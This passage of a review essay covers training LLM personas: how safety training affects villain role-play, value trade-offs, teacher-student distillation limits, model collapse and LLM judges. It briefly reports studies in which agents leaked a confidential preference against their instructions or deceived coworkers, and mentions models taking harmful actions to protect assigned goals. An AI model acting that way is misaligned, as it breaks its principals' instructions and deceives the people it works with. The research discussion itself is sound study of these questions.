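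General chat ability hardly predicted how well models played villains. GLM-4.6 played them best, with a score of 2.96, but ranked only tenth on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote on chatbot answers. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning tied for first on Arena but ranked fourteenth at playing villains. Across the 18 models that Yi and colleagues list, the rank correlation between villain score and Arena score is about −0.02. All 18 are strong chatbots, so a wider range of models might show a clearer link.

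One scene shows the typical fault. Maeve, a queen who relies on charm and deceit, tries to talk her way into the tower of the suspicious king Erawan. Claude Opus 4.1 turned the meeting into a shouting match with insults and shoving, in which Maeve was hostile enough but no longer schemed. GLM-4.6 wrote a battle of wits, though it also lost points for a reckless provocation near the end.

### Suppression or inability

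Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training. Claude models, which they regard as strongly aligned, ranked tenth or lower at playing villains. Models lost more points on average for negative traits (3.41) than for neutral (3.23) or positive ones (3.16). When playing villains, they lost the most points for hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness, which conflict with how developers train assistants to behave.

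The same data also fit a lack of skill. A schemer must pursue one aim while appearing to pursue another, which is hard to write whatever the character's morals. The penalty for cruelty in villains, which safety training surely discourages, was 3.33 points, slightly less than the 3.43 for loyalty in paragons. Monsieur Bamatabois, a cruel and arrogant dandy from *Les Misérables*, was one of the easiest villains to portray, with an average penalty of 0.28. If training had suppressed wickedness in general, he should have been difficult.

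Comparing Claude with GLM can't show whether a teacher's skill at playing villains is suppressed or missing, because the two models differ in far more than safety training. The experiment still needed would give the same 800 characters to one model at three stages of its development, as the base model, after supervised fine-tuning and as the finished assistant. Researchers would then fine-tune the assistant lightly on a few hundred villains from other novels, with an equal number of heroes as a control. If the base model played villains as well as heroes, and the light fine-tuning closed the gap between them in the assistant, the skill was suppressed. If the base model already had the gap and the fine-tuning didn't close it in the assistant, the skill was missing.

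Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, ran part of this experiment. They wrote detailed profiles for 211 characters, about half of them immoral, and tested five open models. Scores differed little between famous and newly invented characters, which is evidence against missing knowledge as the cause. Every model scored lower on immoral characters. Scores fell most on the parts of the profile about motives, especially morals and goals, and held up well on traits like extraversion.

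Jun and colleagues compared one model, OLMo 3.1 32B, before and after preference training with DPO. Before DPO, fidelity to the profile was 15.88 for moral characters and 13.44 for immoral ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Afterwards, the moral score rose slightly to 16.67 and the immoral score fell to 7.01. Preference training roughly halved the model's fidelity to immoral characters, which is direct evidence of suppression. On the average of all three measures, though, immoral characters already scored 4.53 points lower than moral ones before DPO, compared with 7.63 points lower afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning may have caused the earlier gap, or immoral characters may be harder to play. Jun and colleagues did not test the base model.

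They also recovered some of the lost fidelity without any training. Their method runs the model twice at each token, once with the full profile and once with the immoral entries removed, and combines the two scores:

$$\tilde z = z_{\text{full}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{full}} - z_{\text{clean}})$$

With α set to 1, a word that is twice as likely under the full profile as under the cleaned one has its relative weight doubled again. Fidelity to immoral characters rose from 6.39 to 14.38 in Qwen3-8B and from 15.78 to 24.38 in Mistral Small. The method adds no examples of villainy, so the models' word probabilities must already have reflected what the profile implied. Instructing the models to stay in character helped much less, and it made their portrayals of moral characters worse.

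Results on Lai and colleagues' role dilemmas show a similar pattern. Fine-tuning worked in all eight categories of character, whereas asking the same small models to reason step by step produced only small, unstable changes. Harder dilemmas barely changed the results. If the models defaulted to good behaviour because they could not weigh values, difficulty should have mattered more. Still, fine-tuning on answers that favour the role may only have replaced one bias with another.

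*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that when a model's internal activity was changed along a direction associated with evil, the model wrote fluent evil characters, including a "perfect psychopath" who tortures for fun. The disposition is clearly available, but models can already write crude villains like this one. The result doesn't establish that the model had a latent ability to write a character like Maeve.

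### Honesty against kindness

Most personas developers want are decent people with two good values in conflict, so villains are a special case. Psychologists study Marta's conflict, between honesty and kindness, by looking at how people comment on a friend's bad cake.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used a formula for the value of a remark *u* when the speaker's true opinion is *s*:

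$$U(u; s) = \omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}(u; s) + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}(u; \phi)$$

The first term measures how well the listener can work out the opinion, and the second how good the listener will feel. The third measures how well the remark conveys the mixture of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. This mixture, φ, runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. People who want to be both honest and kind about a one-star cake tend to call it "not amazing".

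The models, from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose among eight such remarks. Without instructions about which aim to pursue, they strongly favoured information, and a little reasoning raised φ by about another 0.2. When told to pursue both aims, they projected a more balanced mixture. But instructions to favour one aim moved them further than the same instructions move people. These models do over-commit in the way premise 2 describes, and a plain prompt reduced this.

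Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, collected short free-form replies from 156 people and from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, then asked another 156 people to choose between human and model replies. The judges preferred the model's reply in 66% of trials overall and in more than half of the trials for every goal, including being both honest and kind. The human writers were online participants, not the skilled authors Liu and colleagues discuss. Even so, models older than Gemini 2.5 Pro were writing single replies that served two values and that readers liked.

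In a multiple-choice version, Zhao and Hawkins also compared base models with their assistant versions. Correlation with human choices rose from 0.66 to 0.73 after assistant training for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 0.65 to 0.66 for Qwen2.5 72B, so the training had not suppressed this skill. But the models lacked variety. Where people spread their choices over several remarks, a model usually settled on one, even when the researchers gave it a range of personas. In free writing, the models also relied too much on hedging where people would build rapport.

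### Value conflicts in 2026 models

Newer models still go wrong when a conflict arises in the middle of a task. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents divided up work on behalf of office employees and knew that Alice wanted to avoid being paired with Bob. Their instructions forbade them to disclose personal information. Of 135 agents that pursued a particular task, 41 revealed Alice's preference, mostly in a channel that Bob reads. They usually did so under pressure from a procedure such as a coin flip or a direct yes-or-no question. Confidentiality instructions also cut the share of agents that deceived nobody from 38% to about 20%. An agent could have been both honest and discreet by replying, "I can't take that one, and I can't tell you why," but many revealed the secret or lied.

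Prompts can shift how models prioritize values. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* put 1,440 questions to ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When told to argue for one side, the other or neither, the models moved in the expected direction in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. When told to put one value above all others, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max ranked it first every time, even when it was power or pleasure, which they had previously ranked near the bottom. These results are evidence against a fixed lean toward certain values, but not evidence of balance, since the prompts told the models to take a side. Under time pressure and with compromise forbidden, all ten models gave more weight to security and less to pleasure.

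According to the literature review in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), models have structured priorities, but these shift when researchers replace multiple choice with open-ended answers. A ranking of priorities from a multiple-choice questionnaire may therefore predict little about how the same model writes Marta.

Models vary in how well they keep secrets while playing a character. *SocialGym* (2026) includes a party game in which players discuss a secret word without letting an outsider guess it. GPT-5-mini said the word in 68% of games and GPT-4o in 96%, counting only games in which no clue had already given it away. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026), the model sees something its character can't know, such as the meaning of a Spanish sentence. Most proprietary models held this knowledge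 back and still used what the character was allowed to know. Other models leaked it, and asking them to write the line as the scene's author helped only slightly.

Recent scores for role-play in general are high but uneven. In *EvolvingWorld* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 averages 95 and GPT-4o 68 across eleven measures of character acting, but Gemini 3.1 Pro (82) scores below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro (85). *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) scores GPT-5.4 at 4.87, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 4.38 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 4.37 for credible and continuous motives over a whole session. A developer therefore can't assume that a newer teacher is better for this purpose.

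### Where premise 2 stands in late 2026

Premise 2 is false as Liu and colleagues wrote it. Models could already be honest and kind in one short reply in 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro did well on the interacting patterns in *HumanLLM*. Neither result is consistent with models being generally unable to write a character who wants two things.

A narrower version of the premise still holds. Given a short profile and a plain instruction, many assistant models still tend to reveal too much or behave too well, and their characters resemble one another. For immoral characters, the evidence suggests that the ability is suppressed, but also that the models have some real difficulty. For guarded characters, it suggests mostly that the models' skill depends on context, at least in the stronger models. The claim that the characters lack variety has the least evidence against it, and improving individual replies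 won't fix that problem.

The case against Liu and colleagues is still weakest for long conversations. The politeness studies used single remarks, the value dilemmas forced a choice, and the session benchmarks didn't isolate conflicts between values. Nobody in this literature has had the strongest models of late 2026 write a hundred full conversations with Kurisu, under several prompts, and counted how many keep her both curious and guarded to the end.

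## Whether a student can do better than the teacher that wrote its data

In premise 3, Liu and colleagues assume that a student can't do better than the text its teacher wrote. A short proof supports this, but it relies on assumptions that real training violates in several ways.

### The imitation bound

Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the teacher gives reply *y* in situation *x*, and $p(y \mid x)$ the probability that the student does. When the developer has a very large number of the teacher's replies, supervised fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy between the two, which Lambert splits into two parts:

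$$H(q,p) = -\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log p(y \mid x) = H(q) + \sum_y q(y \mid x)\log\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

$H(q)$ measures how unpredictable the teacher is, and training the student doesn't change it. The last sum, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so the best possible student by this measure is an exact copy of the teacher. If the teacher has Marta flatter her pupil in 30% of conversations, the best student does too.

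If each reply has a quality score, a student that copies its teacher has the same average score. Training on several teachers can't raise the student's expected score above that of the best one. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that a student trained on several experts learns the average of their probabilities, so its expected score is the average of theirs.

The proof assumes unlimited examples, a student flexible enough to match the teacher exactly, and training that continues until it does. It also assumes that the developer trains on every reply, good or bad, and on nothing else, and that the student sees the same prompts as the teacher, meets only situations like those in its training, and samples its replies in proportion to their probabilities.

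In practice, developers don't train students this way. The student starts with knowledge of its own and trains briefly on limited data. Developers also filter the teacher's replies, give the teacher extra information, or set the trained student to favour its most likely replies. Any of these differences could make a student better than its teacher, and some could make it worse.

The persona experiments so far fit the bound. The *HumanLLM* student stayed below its teacher, and OpenCharacter's student beat its teacher only on toxicity control, where the student's system prompt may have helped. Clear cases of students beating their teachers come from other fields.

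### Averaging out scattered errors

A model's temperature setting controls how strongly it favours likely outputs. Sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the model follows the probabilities it learned, and near zero it almost always picks the most likely option.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on chess. They trained 50-million-parameter models on games from the website Lichess, each limited to games by players below a certain rating. The models saw only the written moves, without a board or the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both played at about a 1500 level.

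Weak players often blunder, but in different ways, so the sound move is frequently the most common one. Picking the most likely move therefore works like a majority vote among the players. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but the gain was concentrated in a few positions and exceeded 5 points in some. A student can also beat a single teacher. Zhang and colleagues proved this for a teacher who usually knows the best answer but sometimes replies at random.

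The model trained only on games by players rated 1500 did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues found that moves in common positions varied less among the stronger players, and they think this left fewer scattered errors to remove.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, showed that a student can far outperform its teachers when their errors are independent. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on text that 100 simulated experts wrote about fictional people and places. Each expert had only 20% of the facts right. The student answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but its accuracy stayed close to the experts' at temperature 1.

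### When errors fall into two camps

Liu and colleagues describe a different pattern, in which a teacher asked for a guarded but generous character produces either an "overly mean" persona or an "over-sharing" one. If a teacher's replies for Kurisu are 45% too cold, 45% over-sharing and 10% balanced, her most likely reply is cold or over-sharing. A second teacher might also get 10% of its replies right but scatter its errors over thirty unrelated kinds, with 3% of replies in each. The table shows how the balanced share changes for each teacher as the temperature falls.

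| Temperature | Balanced replies, errors in two camps | Balanced replies, errors scattered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 27% |
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 80% |

Both teachers write the same proportion of good replies, but the usual way of removing errors makes one student much better and the other much worse. The calculation treats each kind of reply as a single option, but real models apply temperature token by token. The first few words might therefore determine which kind of reply Kurisu gives, and the exact figures would differ.

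A student trained on an equal mix of cold and indiscreet Kurisu replies will be cold half the time and indiscreet the other half, because a language model learns probabilities for whole replies. The two faults would cancel if the student instead predicted a number for warmth, since the average of one value that is too low and another that is too high can be about right.

Abreu and colleagues also studied experts whose errors don't cancel. A student can still beat every expert if each one writes mostly about what they know. With enough experts, accuracy came close to 100% even when each expert knew 1% of the facts. For two experts *a* and *b*, the condition is

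$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g(a \mid x)-g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_x(a)$ is the quality of *a*'s answers to *x*, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the share of the training text on *x* that *a* wrote. A developer could use this by giving one teacher the scenes that call for Kurisu's reserve and another the scenes that call for her curiosity. The student would then learn each side from the teacher that writes it better. However, neither teacher would have shown it a reply that does both.

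To do better than its teachers, the student would have to combine skills that no single teacher combined. Abreu and colleagues tested a simple version of this with questions that need two facts, each known to a different expert. Llama 3.2 1B answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, and more than 60% when it first wrote out the intermediate step. But its training data included 80,000 examples of experts combining two facts of their own, and it did worse with fewer. If value conflicts work similarly, a student would need to see examples of some values being balanced before it could balance others. A small set of human-written conversations might provide those examples.

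### Students that know more than their teachers

A student can also beat its teacher because it already knows more. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by having weak models label data for strong ones. They wanted to know how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger base model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct labels, which set its ceiling. Their measure was the share of the gap that the student recovered:

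$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60 and the student scores 70 against a ceiling of 80, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, and nearly 80% with an extra loss term that rewarded confident predictions. Premise 3 is therefore not true of all students and teachers.

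Burns and colleagues explain that the weak labels only need to show the student which of its existing skills the task calls for. In persona training, this could help a student whose skill is suppressed or appears only in some contexts. For example, a large base model trained on thousands of novels might learn from a mediocre teacher's conversations that it should play a guarded scientist, and then write her better than the teacher did.

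The evidence for this is indirect, though. The language tasks were two-way classification problems, so the students were choosing labels rather than writing. Transfer was poor on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to judging dialogue. Most persona students are also smaller than their teachers, so they have less unused knowledge to draw on.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an exact answer, for simple linear models, to which of a teacher's errors the student picks up. The teacher's squared error is *a* + *b*, where *a* is the part the student can represent and *b* is the part it can't. The student's is *a* + *c*, where *c* is the error it would make even with perfect labels. The student therefore has the lower error whenever *b* is larger than *c*. In one of the paper's examples, two groups of teachers have the same average error of 5, but the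 student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other.

If this carries over to language models, it is discouraging for personas. A student can't easily learn a general rule from an arbitrary slip, such as a wrong date in one conversation, but it can very easily learn to explain everything fully or soften every criticism. It would then drop the teacher's one-off errors and keep its habits, including the failure that Liu and colleagues describe.

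Other theoretical results agree with this. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) separates a teacher's variance, the error due to the particular examples it trained on, from its bias, which is systematic error. It shows that when variance dominates and the teacher is badly tuned, a suitable student can always reduce its error faster than the teacher as the amount of data grows. When bias dominates, the student manages this only in some settings, and when the teacher is optimally tuned, the student never does. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) describes some cases in which the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's and others in which the student gains nothing.

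A student may not need to be the stronger model to do better than its teacher. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), teacher and student are the same kind of linear model, and the student trains on a limited number of the teacher's labels. Those labels contain too little information for the student to reproduce the teacher exactly, which can help it outperform the teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns that a student that trains for too long overfits the weak labels. A developer with a flawed teacher may therefore get a better student by stopping training early.

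### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

Preference training also avoids the limit that imitation puts on a student, because it doesn't train the student to copy replies. It needs only pairs in which one reply is better than the other, even if both are poor. Geng, Ivison and colleagues proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) that this difference in quality, or delta, can improve a student that is already better than both replies.

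Their clearest demonstration counted the sections with bold headings in each answer. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote about 5.9. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three sections lowered this to 4.4, but using DPO to train the model to prefer three sections over two raised it to 81. Training it to prefer two over three reduced the number to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of sections had little effect.

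They then tried the method on general ability. The student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. They trained it to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, without checking which answer in each pair was better. Its average rose to 63.4, although the larger Qwen model scored only 57.5. Training the student instead on the official Tülu 3 preference data, which was made using much larger models and a GPT-4o judge, gave an average of 63.0.

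Lee, Zhou and colleagues (*Decomposing the Delta*, 2026) found the same in mathematical reasoning. Fine-tuning the student on a weak model's solutions made it worse, but training it to prefer those solutions to ones from an even weaker model worked about as well as training it on pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. In a separate test, the student improved from about 71.1% to 71.9% even when both solutions in every pair were wrong, so it must have learned something from how the solutions were written.

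Geng and colleagues also proved a version for a simple classifier. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher point towards the correct answer, where 1 is perfect agreement. Provided the data has enough dimensions and training stops in time, the student is likely to improve if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 s$$

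The term *s* measures how much more the preferred teacher's errors resemble the student's than the rejected teacher's errors do. With teachers at 0.5 and 0.3 and a student at 0.8, the left side is 0.072, so the student improves if *s* is below 0.09. Errors in many dimensions rarely resemble each other by chance, so *s* is usually close to zero.

A student learning a persona may not do better than its teacher. Nearly all teachers and many students are assistant models, with similar habits from similar training. If the larger teacher writes better prose but also has Kurisu reveal more about her research, the training pairs teach the student to reveal more.

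The bold-heading experiment suggests another difficulty. The student used far more headings than anything in its data, whereas a balanced character has to stay between two extremes. If both replies in each pair are too cold and the developer prefers the warmer one, training pushes Kurisu towards warmth, but nothing in the pairs shows where to stop. The developer would also need pairs that prefer the more reserved of two indiscreet replies. None of these experiments used personas, so it is an open question whether combining the two kinds of pairs would produce a balanced character.

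Recent results also cast doubt on the simplest recipe, in which the larger of two models always writes the preferred answer. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo2-1B on data made this way. Its benchmark score fell by an average of 0.14 points across several pairs of models. It rose by 4.80 points with the original data, in which many models wrote the answers and an LLM judge ranked them.

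They argue that the student learns to recognise who wrote the answer instead of what makes it good. Suppose a harmless feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the larger model's replies and $p_r$ of the smaller model's. Someone who looked only at that feature could pick the preferred reply with accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model has Kurisu sigh in 60% of replies and the smaller one in 20%, sighing alone identifies the preferred reply 70% of the time, and more data doesn't weaken the clue. In the actual data, the clues were length and formatting. The larger Gemma model wrote the longer answer in 87% of pairs, and for one pair of models, a classifier given only formatting separated the answers perfectly. Using answers from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, raised average scores for three of four students, but not to the level of the judged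 data.

This is hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' success on Tülu and on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The two teams used different students and different generators, and nobody has isolated which difference matters. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports a similar failure, where one pairing of a 7-billion-parameter model over a 3-billion-parameter one lowered a stronger student's score by 1.3 points. Persona training seems especially prone to this problem because a character's verbal tics are easier to learn than its motives.

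### When a stronger teacher is a worse one

With supervised fine-tuning, the best available teacher is roughly the right choice, as it would be if the ceiling in premise 3 were the only consideration. Geng and colleagues fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter student on answers from Qwen models of different sizes. The student improved only when the teacher was stronger than it was, and it improved more with each stronger teacher.

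With preference training, however, once the preferred answers were about as good as the student's own, better ones hardly helped. Training on pairs in which the 3-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answer improved the student more than fine-tuning on the 72-billion-parameter model's answers. The student got worse when the preferred answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. DPO had lowered the probability of both answers in each pair. Geng and colleagues suspect that this did harm because even the rejected answers were much better than anything the student could write.

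The benefit of a stronger teacher can also depend on the test. When Lee and colleagues used stronger models to write the preferred solutions in their mathematics training data, scores in mathematics stayed almost flat, but scores in science and programming kept rising. A developer who tested only mathematics would conclude that the stronger models had not helped.

For personas, it is uncertain even which teacher is better, because the best chatbots are not always the best at playing a character like Maeve. Li and Cai argue that even a teacher's accuracy on the right task is a poor guide, because only the part of its error that reaches the student matters. They also prove that unlabelled data isn't always enough to tell which teacher is better for a student. Some correct labels are enough, and for personas getting them probably means training small trial students and having people read the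 results.

Long conversations create another mismatch between teacher and student, because the student is trained to continue conversations the teacher wrote but in use has to continue its own. Suppose the student has Marta give an empty compliment in her third turn, something the teacher never had her do. The pupil takes it seriously and asks which pieces to prepare, so the student has to continue a conversation unlike any in its data. This makes another mistake more likely, and each mistake takes the conversation further from the training data.

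Lambert borrows a bound on how a student's errors accumulate from research on imitation in robotics and games. If the student departs from the teacher with probability ε per step, its total loss over *L* steps can grow as fast as ε*L*². Doubling the length of a conversation could then quadruple the loss. Lambert warns that the bound is more of an analogy than a theorem for language models, but it fits the first student from Kuaishou's lab, which deteriorated after ten turns. So a student can also do much worse than its teacher, even if every conversation the teacher wrote was good.

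On-policy distillation reduces the problem, because the student is trained on its own conversations, which the teacher scores. In the same analysis, the loss then grows only in proportion to ε*L*. But the method usually minimises the KL divergence in the reverse direction, which favours matching the teacher's most common kinds of reply over covering all of them. For example, a small student might manage only one of Kurisu's three manners. Its reverse divergence from the teacher is −log 0.45, or 0.80, if it is always cold or always over-sharing, and −log 0.10, or 2.30, if it is always balanced. The method would therefore steer it towards being always cold or always over-sharing. If the teacher were mostly balanced, the same preference would help the developer.

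### When the student becomes the next teacher

Liu and colleagues describe a "recursive" ceiling, which implies that flaws pass from one round of training to the next. The best-known version of this worry is model collapse, in which models train repeatedly on their own output and gradually lose the rarer parts of what they had learned. Lambert credits the finding to 2024 work by Shumailov and colleagues, in which unusual cases disappeared first.

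This happens even when every student imitates its training data perfectly. Suppose a student learns from 20 conversations with Kurisu, of which 9 are cold, 9 are over-sharing and 2 are balanced. It learns these proportions exactly and writes 20 new conversations, which replace the old ones as training data for the next student. The chance that none of the new conversations is balanced is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If that happens, no later student can produce a balanced conversation.

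Average quality holds steady, because the expected share of balanced conversations is still 10% after any number of rounds, but variety shrinks. The chance that two random conversations are of different kinds starts at 58.5% and falls by a twentieth per round on average, to about 35% after ten rounds. If the process runs long enough, only one kind survives, with a 90% chance that it is a bad one. Twenty is a plausible number even for a dataset of 300,000 conversations, which could easily contain only twenty in which a guarded scientist talks about unpublished work.

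If the developer keeps the original conversations and adds each new batch to the pool, each batch is a smaller share of the total than the one before, so its chance quirks matter less. The chance that two conversations differ then never falls below 56% on average, however many rounds follow. This is why adding synthetic data to real data avoids collapse, while replacing the real data does not. But adding data only preserves what was in the pool at the start, so if the first 20 conversations came from a teacher with Kurisu's two faults, the later students keep those faults too.

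Lambert calls model collapse "an outdated worry" and cites two 2024 studies as evidence that developers can train on synthetic data at large scale without it. In Lambert's view, collapse mostly affects a single model that trains on its own unfiltered output, and developers avoid it by mixing in human data, using several teachers, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. That seems right for general abilities, where a developer can see a benchmark score fall. A loss of variety among characters is much harder to notice, because each conversation may still be good on its own.

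A low sampling temperature can speed up the loss of unusual replies. Curci and colleagues generated their training answers at a temperature of 0.2, which makes answers more reliable. At that setting, Kurisu's balanced replies would fall from 10% to about 0.03% in a single round, if temperature acted on whole replies. Favouring likely replies in every round removes the unusual ones that a guarded but curious character needs.

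Quality can also rise over several rounds, but only if there is a way to separate good conversations from bad ones. If a filter triples the odds that a kept conversation is balanced each round, the share of balanced conversations grows from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and then 90% in four rounds.

Without a filter, the improvement tends to come all at once. In *Bootstrapping Language Models*, harsimony (2022) asked whether a model could keep improving by training on its own short stories. In a reply, gwern suggested asking where the new information comes from. A program that plays Go against itself gets it from the rules, which determine who won. But gwern also pointed to an experiment in which a small GPT-3 model learned to translate French much better from a larger model's translations, even though those translations contained very little information about French. Gwern called this "a trick that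 only works once". The small model already knew most of what it needed, and the examples showed it which of its abilities to use.

Persona training probably works similarly. A first round of training on a teacher's conversations can bring out ability that assistant training had suppressed, and the student may then play Kurisu better than its teacher does. A second round on the student's own conversations has little left to bring out. Conversation has no rules for deciding a winner, as Go does, so further progress depends on new human dialogue, different teachers or someone's judgement of which replies are good.

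## Whether a model can recognise dialogue it cannot reliably write

A teacher that keeps Kurisu both curious and guarded once in twenty attempts is useful only if someone picks out the good attempt. Reading all twenty takes people a long time, so developers usually have another model or the teacher itself choose. This works only if recognising a good conversation is easier than writing one. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an LLM judge to check a character's lines against a fixed description, assuming that checking is much easier than staying in character over many turns.

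### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains from checking its own answers. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the answers from a generator *f*. A verifier *g* gives each answer a score $\hat u_g$, and a rule *w* turns the score into a weight, such as 1 for scores of 8 or more and 0 for the rest. The generation-verification gap is

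$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

where $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ stands for the generator's answers after weighting. If 5% of a teacher's replies are good, and 32% of those that pass the filter are good, the gap is 27 percentage points. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a close variant, which compares the accuracy of a single answer with the accuracy of the one a verifier picks from several.

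Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from base models of many sizes and measured how much accuracy rose when each model kept only the answers it rated highly. In mathematics, the smallest models did not gain under almost any method of checking, although they solved some of the problems. With a stable method, the gain as a share of the improvement still possible grew with the computing power used for pretraining. On trivia questions, the gain in accuracy stayed below one point for every Qwen-2 model, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. Small sudoku puzzles are easy to check, yet only the largest models gained from checking them. Qwen-2 72B solved 9% of the puzzles, and 26% of the answers it kept were right.

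The trivia result is what a developer should expect when a teacher lacks knowledge. If the teacher doesn't know that Kurisu speaks no Chinese, it won't notice the mistake of having her speak it when it rereads the dialogue, but the developer can add the fact to the judge's prompt. The sudoku result is more worrying for personas because it shows that checking can take a separate skill even when the rules are simple. Unlike all of these tasks, conversations with Kurisu have no right answers.

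Song and colleagues also paired different generators and verifiers. The gap grew with a stronger verifier and shrank with a stronger generator, whose remaining errors are harder to spot. A developer who already uses the best available model as the teacher therefore has no stronger model to check for its errors, which are also the hardest to spot.

### What a filter does to a rare success

If a share *p* of a teacher's replies is good, the chance that *n* replies include at least one good reply is $1-(1-p)^n$. With *p* at 5% and 32 replies per situation, a perfect judge could therefore find a good reply for about 81% of situations.

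Suppose instead that the judge accepts 90% of good replies and 10% of bad ones. If 50 of 1,000 replies are good, the judge keeps 45 of them and 95 of the 950 bad ones, so 32% of the 140 replies it keeps are good. A judge no better than chance accepts the same share of good and bad replies, so only 5% of the replies it keeps are good, however strict it is.

Drawing more replies doesn't make an accepted reply more likely to be good. With 32 replies to choose from, the example judge accepts at least one 99% of the time, but an accepted reply is still good only 32% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes how, when a model submits one answer out of many, success levels off at the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) argues that the same limit applies in any field where the verifier sometimes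 accepts a wrong answer.

Filtering also works worst where the teacher is weakest. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of accepted answers that are bad as

$$\Psi = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\rho}$$

where α is the share of all answers that are good, ε the share of bad answers that the verifier accepts, and ρ the share of all answers that it accepts. In the example, Ψ is 0.95 × 0.1 / 0.14, or 68%. If only 1% of the replies were good, it would be 92%. When human experts rechecked accepted solutions to mathematics problems for the paper, they found more false positives among problems that had taken the model more attempts. LLM judges doing the same recheck underestimated the number.

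A second judge could help a great deal. The first accepts good replies at nine times the rate it accepts bad ones, so its acceptance multiplies the odds that a reply is good by nine. A second judge with the same acceptance rates and unrelated errors would multiply those odds by nine again.

| Good replies from the teacher | At least one good in 32 | Good after one judge | Good after two judges with unrelated errors |
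|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.9% | 69% | 95% |
| 5% | 81% | 32% | 81% |
| 1% | 28% | 8% | 45% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A second judge adds nothing if it accepts the same bad replies as the first. Song and colleagues required answers to pass three kinds of check by the same model, and the gap for Qwen-2 72B rose only from 2.5 points with the best single check to 3.7. Judges from different companies may also share their errors. *HoWToBench* (2026), a writing benchmark, found that five LLM evaluators agreed strongly with one another, but two of them, GLM-4 and GPT-4o, agreed very poorly with people.

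The bottom row of the table shows the case Liu and colleagues describe, in which the teacher never succeeds. Selection doesn't help there, because the developer still trains on failures, only the ones the judge scored highest.

Repeating the process brings back the loss of variety. Song and colleagues had models train on their own filtered answers, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Each answer became more likely to be right, but a large batch became less likely to contain any right answer. They suspect the models failed to recognise rare correct answers. Balanced portrayals of Kurisu are also rare, so a filter with the same weakness would remove them first.

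### Two studies of judges on dialogue

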